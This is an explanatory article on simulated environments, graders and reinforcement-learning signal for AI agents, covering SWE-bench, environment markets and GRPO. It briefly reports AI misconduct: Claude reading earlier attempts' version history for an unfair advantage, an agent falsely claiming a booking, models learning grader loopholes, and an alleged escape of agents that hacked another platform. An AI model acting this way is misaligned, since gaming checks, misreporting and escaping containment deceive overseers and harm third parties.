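# Simulated environments for training and testing AI agents, and when they stop telling systems apart

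## Environments, tasks and graders

A simulated environment is software in which an AI agent can act and observe the results. An agent here means a language model that pursues a goal over many steps. At each step it runs a program, clicks a button or sends a message, reads what comes back, and chooses its next move. AI laboratories use these environments to train and test agents. The environment may be a copy of a code repository, an imitation of a shopping site, an invented company with its own files and staff, or a small computer network that exists only for practice. A grader, usually another piece of software, scores each attempt.

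*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons not to train agents on live systems: they are expensive to use, they hold private data, and an agent's mistakes do real damage. Nobody can return a live system to an earlier state, so an attempt can't be repeated under the same conditions.

### A bug in a web library

A user of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, reported a bug. The user's program specified the request type, GET, as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`. Under Python 3.4, the library kept the letter b and the quotation marks when it converted the bytes to text, and the malformed request resulted in a 404 "Not Found" error.

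Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 tasks for AI agents in *SWE-bench* from past fixes to 12 Python projects. They collected some 93,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the remaining candidates and discarded any that did not install or did not behave as expected. For one of the projects, Requests, this process left 44 of 2,344 pull requests.

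In each task the agent receives the text of the report and the whole repository as it stood before the fix. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete record of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, working on the Requests bug, which took it ten commands. The model searched for `sessions.py`, a file mentioned in the report, and got two matches, one of them in a folder of build leftovers. It opened the other and saw the first 100 of its 671 lines. It then searched inside the file and found the faulty conversion at line 428. Above that line it inserted three lines, consisting of a comment and a check that decodes the word properly if it arrives as bytes. To test the change, it wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with `b'GET'` to a public test site, and got status 200, which means success. It deleted the script and submitted the change.

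The script was the model's own check, but the score comes from tests the agent never sees. The grading program starts from a fresh copy of the old repository, installs it, adds the test files from the maintainers' fix, applies the agent's change and runs the tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the maintainers' fix is in, so they show whether the bug is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both with and without the fix, and they catch a change that breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests into these two kinds by running them before and after the human fix and comparing the logs. Tasks have a median of one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. All of a task's tests must pass, and a missing result counts as a failure.

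A hidden test can be very short. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a 500-task subset that human developers had screened, gives an example from the algebra library SymPy. According to the bug report, the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test calls `kernS` on that input and checks that the function returns the right expression.

GPT-4 Turbo's change to Requests passed the tests, but it didn't use a conversion function already in the library, which the maintainers' fix calls. Yang and colleagues remark that ignoring existing functions in this way could make code harder to maintain. The tests measure only what the code does when it runs, so how well a fix is written doesn't affect its mark.

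### The parts and the loop

The *environment* in this example is the repository, the operating system around it and the commands the agent may use. Its *state* is the content of the files at a given moment. The *task* is the bug report plus the starting state, paired with the tests. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a corpus of results from 30 agent benchmarks, defines a task as $T=(I,s_0)$, an instruction and an initial state, with one or more graders attached.

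One complete attempt, from first action to score, is a *rollout*. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, and the agent sees only part of it, such as 100 of a file's 671 lines. The model uses that observation and the record of everything before it to choose an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, sometimes partly at random, and returns a new observation. Some actions change the state, as the edit did when `sessions.py` grew to 674 lines, while a search only reveals more of it. The loop ends when the agent submits or uses up its budget, which Yang and colleagues set at four dollars per task. Textbooks call this a partially observable Markov decision process.

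A language model only produces text, so software called a *scaffold* has to turn that text into commands and feed the output back. A test therefore always scores a model and a scaffold together. The scaffold SWE-agent, for example, gives the model a few simple search and edit commands, shows files in windows of 100 lines, rejects edits that introduce syntax errors, and collapses old output to keep the record short. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of tasks with a plain command line and 18% with SWE-agent.

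The *grader* may be code, a second language model working from a written rubric, or a person. Where a task has several checks, the benchmark also needs a rule for combining them. If each check returns $r_i$, equal to 0 or 1, an all-pass rule multiplies them,

$$S=\prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i,$$

so that one failure sinks the attempt. A threshold rule instead asks whether some summary of the checks, such as their average, is high enough. The choice is less innocent than it looks. HarveyAI-Lab, a legal benchmark in the *Messier* corpus, has 1,000 tasks with about 60,000 checks between them and uses the all-pass rule. Krsteski and colleagues found that such a rule can put an agent's success near zero even when it satisfies many of the checks.

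Models do not act the same way every time, so researchers run a task repeatedly. The *pass rate* is the share of a model's rollouts on a task that the grader accepts, so six accepted rollouts out of eight give a pass rate of 75%. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the same 300 tasks, the overall score varied little, but the results on individual tasks changed considerably. Each rollout has to start from a clean copy of the environment, or earlier attempts can affect later ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions internal tests in which the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

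The field uses these terms loosely. Many papers write "verifier" for grader, "trial" or "trajectory" for rollout, and "harness" for scaffold. "Environment" can mean anything from a container with one task to a setting that supports hundreds of tasks.

### The same parts in other settings

Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI. They describe a clone of the rental site Airbnb whose state is a set of listings and prices. The agent reads a structured description of the page and acts by clicking and typing, for example to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, and the grader checks the answer. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a similar exercise with apartments, in which each task comes with a small program that inspects the final state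 of the site and returns pass or fail. When a task changes something on the site, the grader needs to check more than the page the agent sees. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, whose graders confirm that an order exists in the site's records instead of relying on a confirmation page.

In a spreadsheet environment, the state is the workbook. The agent might have to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, since a new task needs little more than a new file and instruction. Repository environments more often have one task each.

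In τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, the environment includes a second language model that plays the customer, for example an airline passenger. The agent under test talks with this customer and looks up and changes records. The customer may reply differently to the same message on another attempt, which adds randomness to the test. According to *Veritas* (2026), a study of software that writes graders, a τ²-bench grader receives the list of messages and the database before and after the conversation. It needs the database because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

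In a practice computer network, the state consists of the files, accounts and running services on several machines, plus whatever access the agent has gained so far. The agent types commands on one machine and reads the output. It can't see most of the network until it finds a way in, so discovering the state is a large part of the work. Grading can be simple. The designers plant a secret string on the target machine, and the agent proves that it got there by reporting the string. Krsteski and colleagues list exact string matching as the grading method of CyBench, a benchmark of security exercises.

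### From game simulators to language models

Environments are much older than language-model agents. For years, researchers used games and simulated robots to study reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Examples include the Atari 2600 games in the Arcade Learning Environment and robots simulated with the physics engine MuJoCo.

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) puts collections like these behind a common interface. A program calls `reset` to draw a starting state and get the first observation. It then calls `step` with an action and gets the next observation, a reward, and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Gym standardises the environment and leaves the agent entirely to the user. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) is a later standard interface of the same kind.

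In the Gym paper, Brockman and colleagues promised to raise an environment's version number whenever they changed it, because scores from before and after a change are not comparable. They also acknowledged that Gym had no hidden test set, so people reported results on the same environments they had used to tune their algorithms. Their proposed remedy was for people to publish their code so that others could judge whether an algorithm had merely been fitted to the task.

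In the older simulators, the designer fixed the possible actions. Li and colleagues see this as the main difference from language-model agents, which act through open-ended text and calls to tools. SWE-bench has been used both with and without an agent loop. In its first experiments, a retrieval program picked out some files and the model wrote its patch in one go. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the tasks that way and 12.47% inside SWE-agent's loop. Large-scale training on such tasks came later. Barber and Denain trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and report that office work is now one of the main areas of growth.

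### Three uses of one environment

The Requests task could be used for reinforcement learning, supervised training or benchmarking. In reinforcement learning, the model tries to fix the bug many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards what the successful ones did. This works only if the attempts differ in score. In supervised training, somebody picks a good rollout and trains the model to reproduce it. Because one rollout is enough, this use is attractive when good solutions are easy to get but a reliable grader is not, or when the attempts are all alike. In benchmarking, the model is not trained, and its scores are used to compare it with other systems.

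Reinforcement learning currently dominates the market. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. The same software can serve both purposes. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name, describes a library that uses the same functions to run and score rollouts for training and evaluation.

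### What training demands and what a test demands

Training and test tasks are not interchangeable, even when they share code. A training set needs many tasks. *POSEIDON* (2026) presents 97,659 training environments made from scientific code repositories. A language model vetted them, and three PhD researchers reviewed a random sample of 600. For SWE-bench Verified, three developers examined every candidate task, and 500 made the final set. The difference in checking is reasonable because each broken task in a 500-task test can shift a score by 0.2 percentage points, while a training run can tolerate some broken tasks.

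Training can tolerate only a limited number of broken tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined websites that a language model had generated for training and found a workable way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks. A model trained on the unchecked sites learned little, because the sites caused many of its failures and the score did not separate these from the model's own mistakes. Checking the environments before training improved learning.

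Training puts more strain on graders than testing does. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) notes that both depend on trustworthy grades, but a bad grade does different damage in each. A loophole in the grader inflates a test score, while in reinforcement learning each exploit is rewarded, so the model learns to use the loophole.

A benchmark's tasks also have to be new to the model. Jimenez and colleagues took their 19,000 training examples from 37 repositories that do not appear in the benchmark. These examples did not need tests, because the model was trained to copy the human fix and so needed no grader. It is hard to keep training and benchmark tasks separate once the benchmark is public. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores on the benchmark had come to reflect how much of it a model had seen in training.

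Finally, a test should stay fixed so that results remain comparable, which is why Gym numbered the versions of its environments. A training set works better if it changes as the model improves, because reinforcement learning gets no useful signal from a task that the model always fails. Such a task can still be worth keeping in a test if someone has shown that it can be solved, because a later model may pass it.

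## Why laboratories buy and build environments, and how they are made

A model that always succeeds at a task has little more to learn from it, so a laboratory needs a steady supply of new tasks. The internet supplied most of the material for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out that reinforcement learning has no such stock, so developers have to make most of the tasks from scratch.

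Text also leaves out most of the steps in a piece of work. The public history of the Requests library contains the bug report and the maintainers' fix, but few of the searches, test runs and false starts in between. Contracts and slide decks usually reach the web only in finished form. A model in an environment carries out the intermediate steps itself, and can learn from its own mistakes as well as from other people's results.

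When software does the grading, each further attempt needs only computing time, so a laboratory can use extra computing power to give its models more practice. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, about 18 months of improvement came from the later stages of training, above all reinforcement learning. Simulation makes practice on this scale possible because many copies of an environment can run in parallel and be reset. Kourabi and Patel say the laboratory behind the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 instances at once.

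Safety testers need simulations because they can't responsibly give an agent the opportunity to break into a hospital's real records to learn whether it would. The simulation must also keep the agent from reaching real systems. Four advocacy groups are suing several AI companies, and in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) they allege that hundreds of agents escaped from supposedly protected environments inside OpenAI in July 2026. They also allege that the agents reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later.

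### What environments cost

The market for environments began with mathematics and code. In interviews that Barber and Denain conducted in early 2026, one person thought demand for mathematics might now be shrinking. Mathematical tasks are easy to write, but a founder had noticed that training on them does less to improve a model's other abilities. Code remains in heavy demand, though the tasks are changing. Some suppliers now build a programmer's whole workplace, with an issue tracker, a code-hosting site and an editor, instead of a single repository with hidden tests. Office tasks include filing expense reports, making slides from a brief and updating customer records. One founder expected demand for these to surge because laboratories look for work that is both valuable and measurable.

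Prices depend on how faithful the copy is and how hard the tasks are. They also seem to be rising, judging by *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a July 2026 SemiAnalysis report by Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
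| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One good coding task, mid-2026 | $5,000 or more | Kan and colleagues |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |

A laboratory pays for a task a second time when it trains on it. Barber and Denain put the computing cost at around $2,400 per task, a figure they take from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. The calculation assumes that a rollout produces 500,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), that a million tokens are worth $15, and that the model makes 64 attempts:

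$$\frac{500{,}000 \times \$15 \times 64}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480.$$

Reusing the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues projected this total for a year ahead. They estimated that a rollout was then about 100,000 tokens long, which gives a total nearer $500. The $15 was also the price customers paid to use the model Grok 4, so it measures the sales a laboratory gives up rather than its spending on electricity and chips.

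A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates only $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. It assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts, a range that includes Erdil and colleagues' total of 320. The estimates differ mainly because the post assumes a price of $0.10 to $1 per rollout, while Erdil and colleagues assume $7.50. One reader of the post thought its estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

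Erdil and colleagues argue that if a laboratory is going to spend thousands of dollars on computing to train on a task, it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task that teaches the model less. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so they had an interest in the prediction, but the $5,000 figure that Kan and colleagues reported eleven months later fits it, at least for code.

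Total spending on environments is harder to establish. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. Newer figures cover all kinds of training data. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, Xu Chao's (许超) Chinese summary of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, puts the big laboratories' data budgets this year at more than $10 billion, apparently combined. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Nobody has published a separate figure for environments in either case.

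Suppliers' revenues are also an imprecise measure. Mercor, which hires experts to make training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. But Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimates that Mercor passes 60–70% of gross revenue on to contractors.

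Even the largest of these sums is small compared with what laboratories spend on computing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion a year for environments would equal about 2.5% of its computing budget.

### Suppliers and in-house teams

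In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that sold environments, most of which had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. These companies compete with older data firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. A founder told Barber and Denain that the older firms' main advantage is that they already have the people. The two kinds of firm have begun to merge. According to Futurum Group's *Mercor's Acquisition of Deeptune*, Mercor announced in July 2026 that it had bought Deeptune, an environment company that had compared its products to "flight simulators" (Fortune, 2026).

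Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a start-up's first customer, probably because it wants competition to bring prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. They also report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser for the user.

An environment loses value as models improve, while selling it to another customer costs almost nothing. Suppliers therefore try to sell each one quickly to many customers, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a 2026 investigation of American suppliers with Chinese customers. Chinese laboratories reportedly ask for the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought because they assume the first buyers have already found the faults. An exclusive contract prevents resale, but the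 supplier's staff still know which mistakes to avoid when they build something similar for a competitor.

Laboratories also make environments themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees said they do this to avoid paying a supplier's margin, to keep training priorities secret, and to use expertise they already have, for instance in AI research. The largest known effort is at Meta, where a new engineering division has a team for tasks, data collection and evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*.

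Accounts of its size differ. Kan and colleagues write that about 3,000 engineers will make tasks and environments full-time. *Conscripting engineers to make training data won't push AI*, a critical essay, repeats The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter's count of 4,500 to 5,000 reassigned software engineers. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) gives a figure of 7,000, but this covers several new groups, including some that develop products. Even the lowest count is large for the trade. By comparison, the hours that experts logged with Mercor in the second quarter of 2026 equal the work of about 4,800 full-time people.

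### From a workflow to a finished task

The data company Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep so that agents could practise office work, according to a summary by the radio station WOWO of a report in The Atlantic. Its fictional employees have salaries and personal lives, and they often burn out. The Atlantic found that such simulated workplaces come with financial records, performance reviews, emails, disputes and gossip. Another simulation concerns a wrongful-death suit against an assisted-living home and contains more than 100 invented documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate.

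Building an environment starts with choosing a workflow. Kan and colleagues observe that bankers or lawyers who have to invent a difficult task from nothing often produce a contrived one. Their example, from OpenAI's collection of office tasks, GDPval, is a prompt of more than 1,000 words that asks for a travel itinerary and supplies all the details a real assistant would have to gather from emails, messages and websites. They would rather start from screen recordings of people at work, which show what the job involves. Data companies are looking for firms that will let them make such recordings, and Meta has begun to track its employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements.

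Engineers then build the software and fill it with data. Some write a copy of a website or program. Others put the real program in a container and add a layer that translates the agent's commands, such as a click at certain coordinates, into actions and returns the result. Several programs can share one environment, so a simulated colleague can send a chat message halfway through a coding task and ask for something different. The quality of this work varies a great deal. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers have an AI throw together a buggy website that is useless for training. An invented company's documents must also agree with one another. If a task at a firm like Cirrus Sleep depended on a missing payment, the ledger, invoices and emails would all have to be consistent with it.

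People who know the trade write the instruction, a model solution and the grader. When the outcome is a definite state, such as a corrected record, a program can check it. For a slide deck, a supplier might hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric. According to Kan and colleagues, a language model given recordings of thousands of people doing nearly the same job can draft most of the rubric, leaving a person to review it and weight the criteria.

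A second expert then attempts the task without having seen the solution. This check, called a blind solve, shows that the task is possible if the expert succeeds. A founder told Barber and Denain that without it, nobody can be sure whether a task that the model always fails is hard or broken. The builders also test the grader by looking for ways to score well without doing the work, such as finding the answer online. Interviewees called resistance to such tricks the most important mark of quality and said that achieving it takes many rounds of repair.

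Finally, the builders run a current model on the task many times and measure its pass rate. If the model always fails or always passes, they change the task or drop it. Experts spend much of their time making tasks hard enough. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, or about $8,000 in salary per task. Many suppliers can find experts, but supervision limits their growth. They struggle to check the work, and especially to make sure that contractors aren't handing it to a language model.

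### Environments that models write

Some laboratories have language models design the environments. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes one such system, gives the usual reason: designing environments by hand is so expensive that it limits their number and variety.

Code is the easiest place to start, because public repositories already contain real software, bugs and tests. SWE-rebench, which builds on SWE-bench's method at a larger scale, began with 450,000 pull requests. Kourabi and Patel write that it filters them in much the same way as SWE-bench, but uses a language model to read each project's files and write the installation instructions. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original pull requests.

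Other systems get more tasks from each repository by damaging working code. SWE-smith has a model insert subtle errors into functions or undo past fixes, and also makes mechanical changes such as deleting a loop. It keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. Li and colleagues' survey describes CLI-Gym, which applies the idea to whole systems: agents deliberately break a working command-line setup, and the task is to repair it. *CUA-Gym* (2026) calls altering something that works and checking the repair with a program the dominant recipe for agents that operate computers.

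Where no software exists to build on, a model has to write everything. *Agent World Model* (2026) begins with a short scenario and a set of tasks. A model designs a database that could support those tasks and fills it with made-up records. It then writes the tools the agent will use to read and change the records, and finally the code that checks the result. *Agent-World* (2026) collects its data from the web instead of making it up. A single pass tended to produce small, simple databases, so the system repeatedly prompts a research agent to enlarge them.

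The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used both mined and invented environments to train one of its main models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that an agent wrote 1,827 environments, including their tools, and added more tools when the existing ones were not enough to solve a task. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek also extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for the same model. *OpenComputer* (2026) has far fewer tasks, 1,000 across 33 desktop applications, but its developers designed them around parts of each application's state that a program can inspect.

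Generating many tasks is easier than generating sound ones. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* examined generated websites and found that fewer than half of their tasks had a workable solution. *AutoGym* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to the fact that most generators write the task before they know whether the environment contains a valid solution. It also finds that when a model writes a task in one go, models of the same class can usually solve it, and that such tasks rely on a model's opinion of what is correct. AutoGym therefore begins with a blueprint of the valid solutions and derives the environment and the grader from it.

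A simpler safeguard is to make the generator solve its own task. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) uses an environment for training only if the reference solution passes the tests. This removes tasks that don't run, but because one model writes the instruction, the solution and the tests, all three could reflect the same misunderstanding. Other systems use agents other than the generator to check the task, much as a human supplier uses a blind solve. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), several different agents attempt each task, and a judge that can inspect the environment before and after each attempt looks for errors in the grader.

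DeepSeek's more recent *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. One agent builds the task and removes traces of the answer, several others attempt it, and an inspector reads their attempts for factual errors, unfair tests and loopholes. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through the checks again. Some of the raw material comes from DeepSeek employees' reports of cases where the model failed them. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes automatically filtering out graders that don't work and withholding test files that would reveal a planted bug.

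A task can pass all these checks and still be too simple. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measures the depth of command-line tasks in turns, each a step in the exchange between agent and environment. The researchers generated new tasks from existing environments and compared them with the original tasks in 35 of those environments. The original had a depth of one turn in 26 cases, while the new tasks all had a depth of at least 20. Generating 105 accepted tasks cost $113.66, or $1.08 each, excluding the cost of testing them and measuring their depth.

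Generating a task costs about a dollar, thousands of times less than paying an expert to make one, yet the use of both methods has grown. Erdil and colleagues expected laboratories to turn away from mass-produced tasks as computing costs rose. Prices for the best handmade tasks did rise, but DeepSeek was still investing heavily in generation in September 2026. The cheap tasks have also changed since that forecast, because a generator that has several agents attempt and repair each task uses computing power to achieve quality that would otherwise require paying experts.

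## How an attempt becomes a training signal, and why difficulty matters

Once a task has a working grader, a laboratory can use the scores to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The usual method is a *policy gradient*. The "policy" is the model, which gives every possible next token a probability. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the weights so that the tokens the model wrote become slightly more likely if the attempt scored well and slightly less likely if it scored badly. A rollout also contains file listings and test output from the environment. The program leaves these out of the update, as described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models.

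A pass is more informative on a task that the model almost never passes than on one it always passes. The program therefore subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score, from each score, and the difference is the *advantage*. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, note that subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on what the model did in that attempt.

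An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets the baseline from a second network called a *critic*, which learns to predict scores. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the critic is commonly about as large as the model being trained, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a less demanding alternative, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task with one another.

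### One success in eight

In GRPO the model makes $G$ attempts at a task and the grader gives them scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ receives this same advantage. The original method also limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

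Suppose an agent tries the Requests bug eight times and passes once. The mean score is 0.125. The success lies 0.875 above it and each failure 0.125 below, so the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.875^2+7\times0.125^2}{8}}\approx0.331.$$

The success gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331\approx2.65$, and each failure gets $-0.125/0.331\approx-0.38$. The eight advantages add up to zero. With four successes and four failures, each success would get $+1$ and each failure $-1$, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rare.

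If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task at that step.

### How often a group is uninformative

If the attempts are independent and the pass rate is $p$, all $G$ pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of an uninformative group is therefore

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

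| Pass rate | Uninformative groups, $G=8$ | Uninformative groups, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 50% | under 1% | almost none |
| 70% | 6% | almost none |
| 95% | 66% | 4% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems for which the pass rates of one small model are public. The share of problems giving no signal would be 44% with groups of eight attempts and 17% with groups of 64. The model had passed 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none.

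Larger groups help less with hard tasks than the table suggests. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 has a 73% chance of containing a success. Eight separate groups of eight, which use the same number of rollouts, have the same chance of containing at least one success between them. The main advantage of the larger group is that each success is compared with more failures. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which makes sense only for a laboratory that can run many rollouts per task.

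Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, describe a training run that got stuck in this way. They trained versions of a small coding model on worked solutions for 1 to 5.8 passes through the data, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning, with attempts in groups of eight. The version trained longest on worked solutions started reinforcement learning with the highest pass rate, 18.7%, but did worst. At its best, it solved 48% of the test problems within ten attempts, compared with 81% for the version trained least on them.

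In one run, the worst version's pass rate on the test problems had fallen to 2% by step 200. If the training tasks were as hard for it on average, at least 85% of its groups were uninformative, and the share would be higher if some tasks were easier than others. This helps explain why the model only partly recovered, but not why its pass rate fell. Aphale and Liu attribute the fall to a loss of variety in the model's eight attempts at each task, which were nearly identical after so much imitation. A second model started with pass rates above 35%, and all its versions improved slightly.

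### Why the signal peaks at one half

A pass-or-fail score $r$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $p$. Since $1^2=1$ and $0^2=0$, $r^2$ is the same as $r$ and also has mean $p$. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=p-p^2=p(1-p)=\tfrac14-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The last form shows that the variance is greatest, at one quarter, when $p=\tfrac12$. This matters for training because GRPO works by contrasting passes with failures. Two attempts chosen at random have different results with probability $2p(1-p)$, which also peaks at one half. A group of eight with four passes contains 16 pairs of a pass and a failure, but a group with one pass contains only seven.

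Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update on a task equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a direction pointing from the average failure towards the average success. In large groups, the size of the update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. At a pass rate of 2%, GRPO's update has 28% of its maximum strength and Dr. GRPO's has only 8%. This is why many laboratories choose training tasks by pass rate, which also matters when a task serves as a test.

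The peak is broad, however. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that with groups of eight, at least 83% of groups are informative at any pass rate from 20% to 80%. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) argues that tasks with middling pass rates largely lose their advantage if progress is measured on $\arcsin\sqrt p$, the scale that GRPO in effect maximises. On that scale, an improvement from 12% to 19% counts for about as much as one from 50% to 60%, and GRPO gets a similar signal from every task whose pass rate isn't close to 0% or 100%.

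High variance doesn't guarantee there is anything to learn, either. If a simulated customer's random choices decide whether an agent passes, the agent could pass exactly half the time even though its successful attempts are no better than its failed ones.

Developers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial coding agent, rejects the division because it can magnify trivial differences. Cursor also rewards qualities such as brevity, so eight correct attempts might score 1.000 seven times and 0.999 once. After the division, the slightly wordier attempt would get an advantage of $-2.65$, the same as if it were the only failure in the group. But dropping the division weakens the signal from hard tasks. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial tasks, and the average pass rate on the hardest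 quarter reached 99% with the division and 88% without it.

### Critics and batch-wide baselines

The formula for uninformative groups applies only when the baseline comes from the group's own scores. This includes the leave-one-out method, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage, where $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, so both are zero when all the scores are identical. Aphale and Liu's suggestion that leave-one-out partly hides the problem therefore can't be right for those groups.

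With a critic, by contrast, if the predicted chance of success is 30% and all eight attempts fail, each attempt gets an advantage of $-0.3$ and the weights change. A batch-wide baseline, which averages scores over many tasks, has a similar effect. If the average is 0.4, each attempt gets $-0.4$ in a group of eight failures and $+0.6$ in a group of eight passes.

These updates don't always contain information. On a task that the model can never solve, each update makes one kind of failure less likely and so makes others more likely. Over many attempts, these changes cancel out and leave only noise. No baseline of this sort can therefore make a task with a pass rate of exactly 0% or 100% useful for training. For tasks in between, $p(1-p)$ still matters. In Bay and Yearick's simplest model, a single parameter controls the pass rate $p$, which rises with that parameter at a rate of $p(1-p)$,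 whatever the baseline.

### One score for hundreds of actions

GPT-4 Turbo fixed the Requests bug in ten commands, but Cursor's agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a hard task. The final score applies to every token the agent wrote, so if the attempt passes, a pointless search gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. With enough attempts, pointless searches would appear equally often in passes and failures, and their credit would average out, but long attempts are expensive, so fewer are run.

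One remedy is to work out which steps mattered. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the model periodically replaces its long record with a summary that cites the important earlier steps. The training program then compares the cited steps across the group of attempts. A step gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed attempt does, and it gets a larger penalty if only failed attempts cite it.

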